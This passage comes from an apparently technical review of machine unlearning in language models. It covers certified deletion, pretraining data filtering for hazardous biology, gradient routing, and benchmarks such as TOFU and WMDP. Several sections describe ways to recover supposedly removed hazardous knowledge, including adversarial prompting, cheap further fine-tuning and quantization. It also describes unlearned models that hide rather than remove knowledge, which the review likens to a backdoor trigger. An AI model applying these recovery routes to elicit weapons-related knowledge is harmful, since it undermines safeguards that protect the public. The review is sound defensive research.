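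This arithmetic covers one simple baseline and sets no lower bound for other methods. Noise can also be much larger than the training signal without ruining a model. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes private training of 4.6 million adapter weights, which are small additions to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise vector in each step was eight to nine times as long as the largest possible signal from the data. With the same noise per weight across the whole model, it would be about 150 times as long. Private training can tolerate such ratios because each step's noise is independent and partly cancels out, while the signal accumulates. Google trained all one billion of VaultGemma's parameters privately. Output perturbation adds all its noise at once, so the noise can't average out over many steps.

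In problems with a single best solution, the developer has another way out. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) bounds the expected distance between the unlearned weights and the best weights for the retained data by

√(r² + σ²d),

where r is a limit on how far the optimiser was from the best weights before the noise. The dimension d appears here too, but σ is proportional to r, so longer optimisation shrinks both terms. For seven billion parameters and a guarantee of roughly the same strength as above, r would have to be about 830,000 times smaller than the error one is willing to accept. If each pass through the data halves r, that takes only about 20 extra passes. Language models cannot use this remedy because two training runs do not approach the same weights, so training for longer does not close the gap that the noise has to hide. Without convexity,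 then, the dimension becomes a much harder problem.

### Attempts to reduce the noise

Dolgova and Stich tried Koloskova's method on ViT-Tiny, an image network that, like a language model, is a transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of fine-tuning did not restore it.

Their own method divides the weights into blocks, usually between two and ten, and adds noise to one block at a time while the others stay fixed. Each weight receives no less noise, but with ten equal blocks each step disturbs only a tenth of the model. They proved that the privacy losses of the blocks add up to the same overall guarantee. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks of millions of parameters instead of thousands, accuracy fell less during unlearning and recovered better. When one whole class of CIFAR-10 images was deleted, the unlearned model scored 83.4% on test images, against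 86.1% for a retrained one, and unlearning took under a minute instead of 46.

Much of this speed depends on a second change, in which Dolgova and Stich replaced the worst-case limit C₀ with half of Δ, an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models. This removes the need to protect against random starting weights, so their argument about the computation needed for retraining no longer applies. But the certificate is then valid only if the estimate is right, as they acknowledge, and they show how to recalculate ε if it later proves too low. They estimated Δ by training ten pairs of models, with one of each pair trained on altered data, and measuring the distance between the models in each pair. Even if Δ were set to the largest of the ten distances, an eleventh pair would exceed it about one time in eleven, while δ is meant to be one in 100,000. For a large language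 model, this calibration alone would require many full training runs.

Benarroch and colleagues reduced the noise by fitting it to the record the developer wants to delete. Most methods add enough noise to hide the most influential record possible, although most records have much less influence. If training itself is free of noise, the developer can measure how far each record moves the weights at every step and keep a running total for it. The noise added to delete a record is then proportional to that record's total.

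They tested a version for noisy training on a model that estimates distances in photographs of rooms. The model is a ridge regression with 1,537 weights that takes its inputs from a frozen image network. The required noise was lower than the worst-case level by a median factor of 11, and by a factor of at least two for 98.9% of the 38,400 training points. At ε = 0.1, the typical error was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the points they examined, compared with 3.7 to 3.9 metres for differentially private training.

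The proof requires that a training step never moves two models further apart, which holds for smooth convex losses if the steps are small enough. Benarroch and colleagues say the main obstacle to extending their certificates to deep models is controlling how much each example influences the model in non-linear training. The approach might also help less with hazardous knowledge than with privacy, because a developer would delete a large group of related documents, whose influences on the weights may well point the same way and add up.

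Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, studied models with about as many parameters as training examples. Older convex proofs require the curvature of each example's loss to stay between two fixed positive limits. In ridge regression of this size, keeping the curvature below the upper limit forces the penalty to stay at a fixed strength. Each of n examples then gets only a 1/n share of the penalty, so the curvature of its loss falls below the lower limit as n grows. Zou and colleagues relaxed these conditions and concluded that even one deletion takes at least two Newton steps.

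Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, showed that one step is enough under a different measure of closeness. Their measure, *Gaussian certifiability*, requires that telling the unlearned model from its reference be at least as hard as telling whether a number was drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on ε, both with a standard deviation of 1. At ε = 1, an observer who accepts false alarms 5% of the time would recognise an unlearned model at most about 26% of the time.

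This measure suits Gaussian noise, whose total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The measure that Zou and colleagues used led them to a kind of noise whose length grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With 10,000 parameters, their noise is about 100 times as long as Gaussian noise for the same nominal ε. The error it masks must therefore be much smaller, which is why they need the extra Newton step.

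This improves the theory, but it applies to generalised linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. The number of deleted records also has to grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of examples, which is about 32 for a million examples.

### What exists for language models

VaultGemma's guarantee covers all its weights and all its training data, but only for one short sequence at a time. Other published guarantees for language models mostly concern data added after pre-training.

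*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes DP2Unlearning as offering formal guarantees that gradient-based unlearning cannot. In *DP2Unlearning*, Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) first train a model on a privacy-protected version of the new data and save it as a base model. To delete some documents, they go back to the base model and fine-tune it on the unprotected versions of the remaining documents. The deleted documents can then affect the final model only through the training on protected data.

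They tried this with Phi-1.5B and Llama 2 7B on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The method took about half as long as retraining on those data. When they deleted 5% of the data from Llama 2, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's scores on the deleted questions from those of a model that had never seen them. The unlearned model's overall usefulness score was 0.53, against 0.57 for the retrained model.

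The guarantee may be weaker than the stated ε = 1 suggests. Differentially private training was too computationally demanding for Llama 2, so Al Mahmud and colleagues protected the text itself by randomly replacing noun phrases with similar ones. Privacy losses add up across replacements, so if ε = 1 applies to each replacement, as their formula implies, a passage with 20 replacements has ε = 20. They consider values above 10 too weak. The guarantee also doesn't cover what Phi and Llama 2 had learned in pre-training.

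Some exact methods keep different parts of the data in separate parts of the model. The best known, SISA, divides the training data into shards, trains a model on each and combines their answers. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the models that used it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls this approach "rarely practical" for modern language models, because it needs special training pipelines and far more storage. It also saves little retraining when the data to be deleted is scattered. If 100 such documents fall at random into 20 shards, each shard has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one.

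*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reduces the computation needed for deletion by training small add-on components separately. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) merge up to 2,500 separately fine-tuned models. Their method needs up to 250 times less computation for a deletion than other merging methods. Both approaches delete fine-tuning data and leave the underlying model unchanged.

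The closest result to deletion from all the weights of a sizeable language model is a form of retraining. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded every random seed, learning rate and batch during a training run, then repeated the run with blanks in place of the deleted examples. For Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay was bit-for-bit identical to a separate run without those examples. However, deleting a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run, which took 3,183.

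The replay has to start before the first deleted example, so deleting one example at a random position means repeating half the run on average, and deleting 20 means repeating about 95%. Removing hazardous documents scattered through a training set would therefore require almost complete retraining. The recorded run also only briefly continued the training of an existing model, Pythia, so the method could not delete anything Pythia had learned earlier.

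None of this work is about hazardous knowledge, and nobody seems to have published a stability certificate for removing such knowledge from a language model. There also seems to be no (ε, δ) certificate with a useful ε for deleting a large share of a language model's pre-training data from all of its weights without retraining.

A certificate for image generators addresses a concept directly, but it does not use stability. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how often an attack makes an unlearned model draw the forbidden concept. It adds allowances for sampling error and for mistakes by the classifiers that judge the images, and so gets an upper bound on the true rate. The bound needs no reference model and concerns the behaviour people worry about. But it applies only to the kinds of prompt and attack tested, so it lacks a stability certificate's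 protection against untried attacks.

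## Whether a model that never saw the text lacks the knowledge

A perfect certificate would guarantee that an unlearned model is exactly as safe as its reference model, so the certificate's value depends on how safe the reference model is. Researchers have come closest to building a reference model by filtering hazardous text out of the training data. A model trained on the filtered data is the reference model if the forget set is the text that the filter removed.

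### Training on filtered text

The most thorough public experiment of this kind is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on unfiltered text, while the others trained on text filtered to remove the kind of biology that WMDP tests.

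The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms that another language model extracted from the WMDP collection of hazardous biology papers. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. The rest are flagged, and a small classifier can then check them and return those it classifies as harmless. O'Brien and colleagues' "strong filter" skips the classifier and drops every flagged document. Their "weak filter" uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, which come from higher-quality sources, and there it removes about 5% of documents instead of 9%. Even when applied throughout training, the full filter added less than 1% to the computation.

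The original WMDP questions would have been a poor test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the multiple-choice questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the test measures how probable the model finds each answer by itself. Guessing scores about 25% on both. These are the results, in percent, with general ability averaged over four standard tests:

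| Training text | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the test scored each answer separately, but on multiple choice they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Some of that margin may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. Even the unfiltered model had fairly little knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped extending its training once it reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test.

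An unlearned model that scored near 35% on multiple-choice questions would be a success by the standard of these filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity on hazardous text, and it produced lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did. Suppressing knowledge can therefore look better on an ordinary test than never having learned it.

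### How long the ignorance lasts

The order reversed when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on the WMDP papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted best, withstanding over ten times as much of this training as defences added after the original training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is the expected result if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover, since general articles can restore hidden knowledge but teach little specialist biology.

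The resistance is modest in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is less than 0.06% of what the models had already trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the documents to be harder to get than the computing, and think that collecting good ones could cost tens of thousands of dollars. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse this safeguard with less than $100 of computing.

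Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment, published in October 2026, gives a less favourable picture of filtering. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text. The researchers trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data without viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 on average for viral proteins, and barely changed it for other proteins. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of computing and less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training. The researchers call filtering "moderately effective" but "not durable" against an attacker with modest computing and the relevant data.

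The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, a model with little knowledge of a subject learned it from new material, and in Maiwald and colleagues' tests, larger models cost more to teach. O'Brien and colleagues compare the cost of this teaching with the much lower cost of undoing unlearning, while Maiwald and colleagues compare it with an attacker's budget. Even if a certificate showed that an unlearned model of this size matched a filtered one, someone who already has the documents might therefore be able to teach it the hazardous knowledge for about $100.

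### Does filtering work better on larger models?

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of Anthropic's training data. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its margin above chance, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. They did not test whether further training would reverse the effect.

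Other developers also filter data but disclose little about it. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had filtered data for its open-weight model, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

Two studies from 2026 found that filtering has more effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method hides individual medical words and phrases rather than dropping whole documents. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth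 of the computation. For a model filtered by dropping whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same trend in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which are present in any text. Larger models may learn more that is specific to a subject, and so lose more when a filter removes text on that subject.

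This trend concerns the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, but the level of capability a model reaches matters more for safety, and a filtered model can become more capable even as the gap widens. Between the smallest and largest of Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models gained about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, although they had trained on no viral proteins.

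### What the filter misses

Any hazardous document that a filter misses becomes part of the retain set, so the reference model learns from it. If 1% of a 500-billion-token data set is hazardous and a filter catches 98% of the hazardous text, the model still trains on 100 million hazardous tokens, about a third of the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models.

O'Brien and colleagues measured a 98% catch rate for their list of terms, but that rate probably applies to only one kind of document. It comes mostly from WMDP papers and versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The researchers also tested web pages, but they drew those pages from documents the list had already flagged, so they could not find hazardous pages it had missed. On the same test, more than half of the documents the list flagged were harmless.

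A filter can do well in tests and badly in use. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they compared their classifiers on artificial ones. The classifier with the highest score was the least useful. When they added it as a second check on the training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without any filter. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

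A filter can miss short passages as well as whole documents. Rathi and Radford argue for filtering words instead of documents, partly because GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages. They also find that a poor classifier can still work if the developer sets it to remove more text and accepts losing harmless material.

Researchers disagree about whether filtering errors matter more as models grow. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites data-poisoning studies in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as model size increases. If hazardous documents work the same way, larger models need more accurate filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the question as unresolved.

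### What a model can infer from the rest

Barez and colleagues worry that a model could rebuild deleted knowledge from harmless science. This worry would apply even to a perfect filter. Maiwald and colleagues' results illustrate how this might happen. Their filter removed viral proteins but left in similar proteins from other organisms, and for some viral families it barely changed the models' predictions about mutations. When a wider filter also removed the similar proteins, the models still had some ability on viral ones.

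It is unclear how far this applies to language models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research in which language models inferred facts from scattered hints in their training data, and asks whether dangerous abilities could arise this way from text that a filter had approved. *Deep Ignorance* offers some reassurance, since its filtered models scored near chance on one of the two biology tests. But those models were small, had no training in following instructions, and answered questions about single facts. A stronger model would have more chance to infer what it had not read if a question took several steps of reasoning.

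The breadth of the filter probably also matters. The same review reports that removing a whole field of science or engineering has produced more durable ignorance than removing a niche topic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. One plausible reason is that a model can still learn most of what it needs to understand a niche topic from the neighbouring material. But Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) say in *Gradient Routing* that a biology filter broad enough to keep out weapons knowledge might make the model useless for biology. Bogen and colleagues saw the same dilemma in chemistry.

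### Hazardous information in the prompt

Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from the abstracts of WMDP papers. Non-experts should find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well when the prompt contained the abstract. A model that can search the web could fetch such a passage itself.

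Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped. The model did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking interferes with using text about the subject as well as recalling it. But every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues both trained the models further and gave them the abstracts.

A deletion certificate does not rule out any of this. A model that lacks the knowledge may still be able to help someone who has it, as with the pasted recipe in Bogen and colleagues' example.

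### Confining what the text teaches

Some researchers train on all the data but confine the effect of chosen text to one part of the system, which the developer can later remove. The oldest of these designs is SISA, from *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019). SISA splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. It feeds in each shard in slices and saves the model before each new slice, so retraining can resume from the last version that had not seen a deleted record.

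Sharding gives exact unlearning for any kind of model, with no assumptions about the loss function, because the models for the other shards were never trained on the deleted record. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times faster on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19 points, or about two when training started from an already trained model. Sharding stops saving time once the number of deletion requests reaches about three times the number of shards.

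Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping records that people are likely to want deleted. A developer could extend this idea by putting all the virology in one shard, then deleting it by discarding one model. But that model would have to learn language from virology papers alone, and discarding it would remove no more knowledge than filtering the training data does. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the proof also covers only deletion requests that do not depend on the models already released, which is the same gap as in Ginart and colleagues' basic definition. Wu, Pang and colleagues found in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025) that exact unlearning can also leak the forgotten data to someone who holds both the earlier model and the unlearned one.

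Gradient routing confines the text's influence to part of a single network. The whole network helps predict each piece of text, but Cloud and colleagues block some of the gradients so that training on chosen words mainly changes a designated set of neurons. After training, they delete those neurons and briefly retrain the rest to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues first compared gradient routing with filtering on a model with 28 million parameters, with stories that mention forests or trees as the text to forget. When they had labelled every such story, filtering withstood retraining best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing withstood it better than filtering, but the model performed somewhat worse on other stories. They attribute gradient routing's advantage to *absorption*. Once the designated neurons have learned about trees from the labelled stories, they also help to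 predict the unlabelled ones, which leaves the rest of the network less to learn.

In a larger model with 700 million parameters, they routed only 20 words related to virology. Deleting the neurons at first harmed predictions of ordinary web text more than predictions of hazardous biology papers. After repair and a short retraining on two of the papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on the hazardous papers and only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. Retraining on two papers is a weak attack, so this result is little evidence of how the model would withstand a determined one.

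Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled hazardous changes only the designated weights.
- Text labelled safe trains the other weights with the designated ones switched off.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the designated weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues tested how much knowledge ends up outside those weights by trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters that had trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have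 let the model learn from all of it.

They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, and counted the steps of further training needed to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on all the articles. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps. A model trained without the biology articles needed 325, and one trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles needed 350, as did the model trained with selective gradient masking. Selective gradient masking needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. The models were too small to get useful results on WMDP, so all of this evidence concerns how well they predict text.

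Roland and colleagues built a related system called GRAM, which adds a removable module for each sensitive subject so a developer can keep virology for approved users and delete it for everyone else. With complete labels, it closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. When they left half of the data unlabelled, a filtered model of 800 million parameters predicted the sensitive subjects as well as an unfiltered one did after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. Their retraining attack used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a larger one to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model.

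Of these designs, only sharded training comes with a proof of deletion. In GRAM, the shared part of the 800-million-parameter network also trained on about half of the batches about sensitive subjects, so its weights depend directly on that text. In selective gradient masking, the dependence is indirect. The designated weights help predict unlabelled text, so they affect how the other weights change even if every label is right. A developer could prevent this by labelling all text as either hazardous or safe. Deletion could then be exact, but a hazardous document mislabelled as safe would train the remaining weights directly, as it would if a filter missed it.

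## Whether passing a test shows that knowledge is gone

Most methods for unlearning in an already trained language model don't prove deletion, so the case for them rests on tests. Tests are much better at showing that knowledge remains than that it is gone. If a tester extracts a supposedly removed fact that neither guesswork nor the prompt could have supplied, the model still held it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a different attempt might succeed.

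If 300 prompts drawn at random from a large pool all fail to elicit the hazardous knowledge, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the pool would succeed. But the pool contains only prompts the tester thought of, and an attacker can use others.

Because of the post-processing property, a stability bound limits how much more often any attempt to recover the knowledge can succeed on the unlearned model than on the reference model, including attempts that nobody has made. A test measures only one attempt, so it can refute a claimed certificate but cannot establish one. Suppose an attempt succeeds on 80% of unlearned models and 10% of reference models, and δ is negligible. Then e^ε must be at least 8, so ε must be at least about 2.08, and a claim that ε = 1 is false. An attempt that succeeds equally often on both is compatible with any ε from 0 upwards, including ε = 20.

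### A high score for forgetting

TOFU, a common benchmark for unlearning, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on all the authors and then try to remove what it learned about some of them. They can also train a reference model only on the other authors.

Its main score, *forget quality*, starts from a ratio that compares the probability a model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a right one. Let F_U(x) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and F_R(x) the same share for the reference model. A standard statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between them:

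D = the largest value of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)| over all x.

*TULIP* (2026) explains that forget quality is the p-value of this test, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A score near 1 means that the test found no sign of a difference. It does not show that there is none, especially when there are few questions. The smallest forget set has 40 questions about two authors, so D has to reach 32.5 percentage points before the p-value drops below 0.05. At that size, a score of 0.919 looks excellent but corresponds to a gap of 12.5 points.

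In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, examined what a high forget-quality score can miss. They trained a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on information about the authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Two methods act on the model's input and leave its weights unchanged, and their forget quality fell to 0.006 or less when the forget set grew to 20 authors. Of the four that fine-tune the model, three (NPO, its variant SimNPO, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers) scored between 0.919 and 0.999 at every size of forget set, while RMU scored lower.

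Gupta and colleagues then used a second language model to write and revise prompts meant to draw out the forgotten facts. The prompts came in eight styles for each of the 40 questions, which gave 1,280 responses from the four fine-tuned models. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Leakage, all styles | Leakage, multiple choice |
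|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% |

Without unlearning, the model leaked 87.5% of the time, so even the best method reduced leakage by less than 15 percentage points. SimNPO's near-perfect forget quality did not reflect this.

The leakage figures probably overstate how much knowledge the models retained. A person checked ten of the responses and found that the judge was right on seven. Two of its three mistakes counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. Some right answers are also easy to guess. In one example, the SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Al-Kuwaiti, which means "the Kuwaiti". A model that had not been trained on data about this author might well have given the same answer. The natural baseline is therefore the reference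 model's leakage rate under the same prompts, alongside the rate of the model before unlearning.

The study also used two invented biographies rather than hazardous knowledge, and it isn't clear how that affects the result. Deeb and Roger found invented facts harder to recover by further training than facts from a model's original training, which suggests that real knowledge might leak more.

### How much depends on the wording

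In Gupta and colleagues' study, multiple-choice prompts produced the least leakage for every method. The researchers also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without strategic wording. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) leaked. German had the highest rate, at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. A developer who had tested only these translations would have reported almost complete forgetting. Gupta and colleagues point out that the 2.95% figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because they measured these leaks by word overlap with a reference answer. Word overlap can easily miss a correct answer in another script.

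Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found the opposite pattern for multiple choice. They tested unlearning on facts about 200 famous people, which their models had learned in ordinary training. Rejection tuning, which trains a model to decline questions about a person, lowered the probability of the right answer by 58% on direct questions, which resembled its training examples, by 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions, and by 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent, which trains on plain text instead of questions, lowered that probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple choice.

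Ye and colleagues attribute the second pair of figures to gradient ascent acting on particular words. A model may become unlikely to write "1947" as the year of Stephen King's birth and still pick option A when option A is 1947, because the training never made the letter A less likely. On this account, the method changed what the model tends to write but left much of its knowledge intact.

Multiple choice exposed the most knowledge in one study and the least in the other. These results are compatible because the studies used different methods, facts and measures. But a developer can't pick one format in advance and assume it will expose the most knowledge, and WMDP has only one format.

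A method can also be robust to wording without removing any knowledge. The method Ye and colleagues propose edits the model to treat one person as another, so it answers questions about King as if they were about someone else. This works across formats because every question has to mention King somehow. But the procedure doesn't target the stored facts, which may well still be in the weights.

### Low scores on WMDP

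In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap applied a similar check to hazardous knowledge in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog. They took publicly available models that other researchers had unlearned for the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,987 questions. Besides running the usual multiple-choice test, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the full answers, much as O'Brien and colleagues had done.

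The figures come from a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the 23 models scored close to 25% on the usual test, no better than guessing. But when the researchers compared full answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

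Blind guessing would put the right answer first about a quarter of the time, so "most" is well above chance. But some of the excess may not come from knowledge of cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues found that other models could answer some of WMDP's biology questions from the options alone. If the cybersecurity questions have the same flaw, a set of questions that a model once got right will include many that are easy to guess. Measuring how often a reference model ranks the right answer first would show how much this matters.

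O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models offer a rough substitute. They did better on multiple choice than when each answer was scored by itself, whereas many of the unlearned models did worse. The subject and the selection of questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it points towards suppression. The nine models that didn't rank the right answer first on most questions may have lost the knowledge, or this way of asking may have failed to elicit it.

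Shone and Dunlap also examined why the scores were low, and the press report describes two kinds of suppression. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disturbs the internal calculations, so the model can't use knowledge it still has. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input triggers it. According to 凤凰网, the methods that look most successful on the usual test belong to this group. Selecting methods by their WMDP scores would then favour those that disturb the calculations most effectively.

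In the other kind, the model seems to work out the answer partway through its layers, and the last layers then suppress it before it reaches the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR all have this effect. In both cases training produced the suppression, and the models were not feigning ignorance.

### Networks small enough to read

All of this evidence about language models is indirect, because nobody can directly read what their weights contain. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore studied two-layer networks whose weights they could read. Each network learned to recognise several combinations of inputs, and each combination left a visible pattern in the first layer's weights.

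Kodama and colleagues erased one combination with three methods, tuning each until the network never recognised the erased combination but still recognised the others. By that test, all three methods had worked perfectly. They then measured how far the original pattern had moved, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no relation. The distance was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and at most 0.017 after a second method, which subtracts the weight changes that extra training on the target produces. Both methods left the pattern almost unchanged, but the small change was enough to stop the network from recognising the combination.

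The third method trains a student network to imitate the original using only the permitted data. It gave a distance of about 1, as expected, because this procedure is close to building a reference model. A large distance doesn't prove removal by itself, because shuffling the order of a network's neurons would also move the pattern without removing any knowledge. But the student networks also behaved differently when trained further on the *other* combinations. This training brought back the erased combination in none of their runs, compared with 46% of runs after gradient ascent and 83% after subtraction.

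Language models are much larger and may not behave this way, but the result shows that a model can get a perfect forgetting score even when its encoding has hardly changed.

### When compression undoes unlearning

Knowledge can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Before deploying a language model, developers commonly compress it by rounding each weight to one of a small number of levels. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) unlearned WMDP's biology material from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, then compressed the model to four bits (16 levels) per weight. Where gradient-based methods had clearly lowered the score, compression alone raised it back by roughly five to seven percentage points. They cite an earlier study in which compression restored up to 83% of the forgotten material.

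Rounding erases the changes because they are so small. Unlearning spreads them over billions of weights, and Sadhu and colleagues put the typical change to a single weight at around 0.000001. The rounding levels are at least 0.00084 apart, so a weight that moves from 0.010000 to 0.010001 will almost always round to the same level as before.

If the weights are spread evenly between the levels, about one in 840 will still cross a boundary. In a model of this size, that is about ten million weights, each moving by a whole step. This may be why the scores only partly recovered.

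With some methods, accuracy on the hazardous questions changed little after compression, mostly because these methods had barely lowered it in the first place. Across 94 experiments, they had lowered it by an average of 1.6 points. A developer who checked only whether the score changed after compression would have ranked them highly.

Sadhu and colleagues propose a method that edits about 3% of the weights and enlarges each change until it crosses a rounding boundary. They prove that compression cannot round the edited weights back to their old levels. With this method, accuracy on the biology questions fell by a further four points after compression. The proof guarantees that the edited weights remain different after compression, but it does not show whether the model still holds the knowledge.

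To address that, they offer a measure of what happened inside the model. Let s(e) be the contribution that a connection e makes to the hazardous answers before unlearning, and s′(e) its contribution afterwards. Their measure is

sum of |s(e) − s′(e)| ÷ sum of |s(e)|,

taken over the connections that mattered most at the start. It is 0 if those connections work as before, and Sadhu and colleagues read a value near 1 as a sign that unlearning has dismantled them. Their method scored 1.143. But when they edited a randomly chosen part of the model of the same size, the score was still 0.743, so general disruption can produce much of the effect, and they acknowledge that a high value alone does not certify erasure. Inspecting a model's insides is one more kind of test. It can find knowledge where someone thought to look.

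A certificate would automatically cover compressed versions of the model. Without one, a developer can at least test the compressed version that users will get. For an open-weight model, even these tests are incomplete, because users choose how to compress it.

### When suppression may be enough

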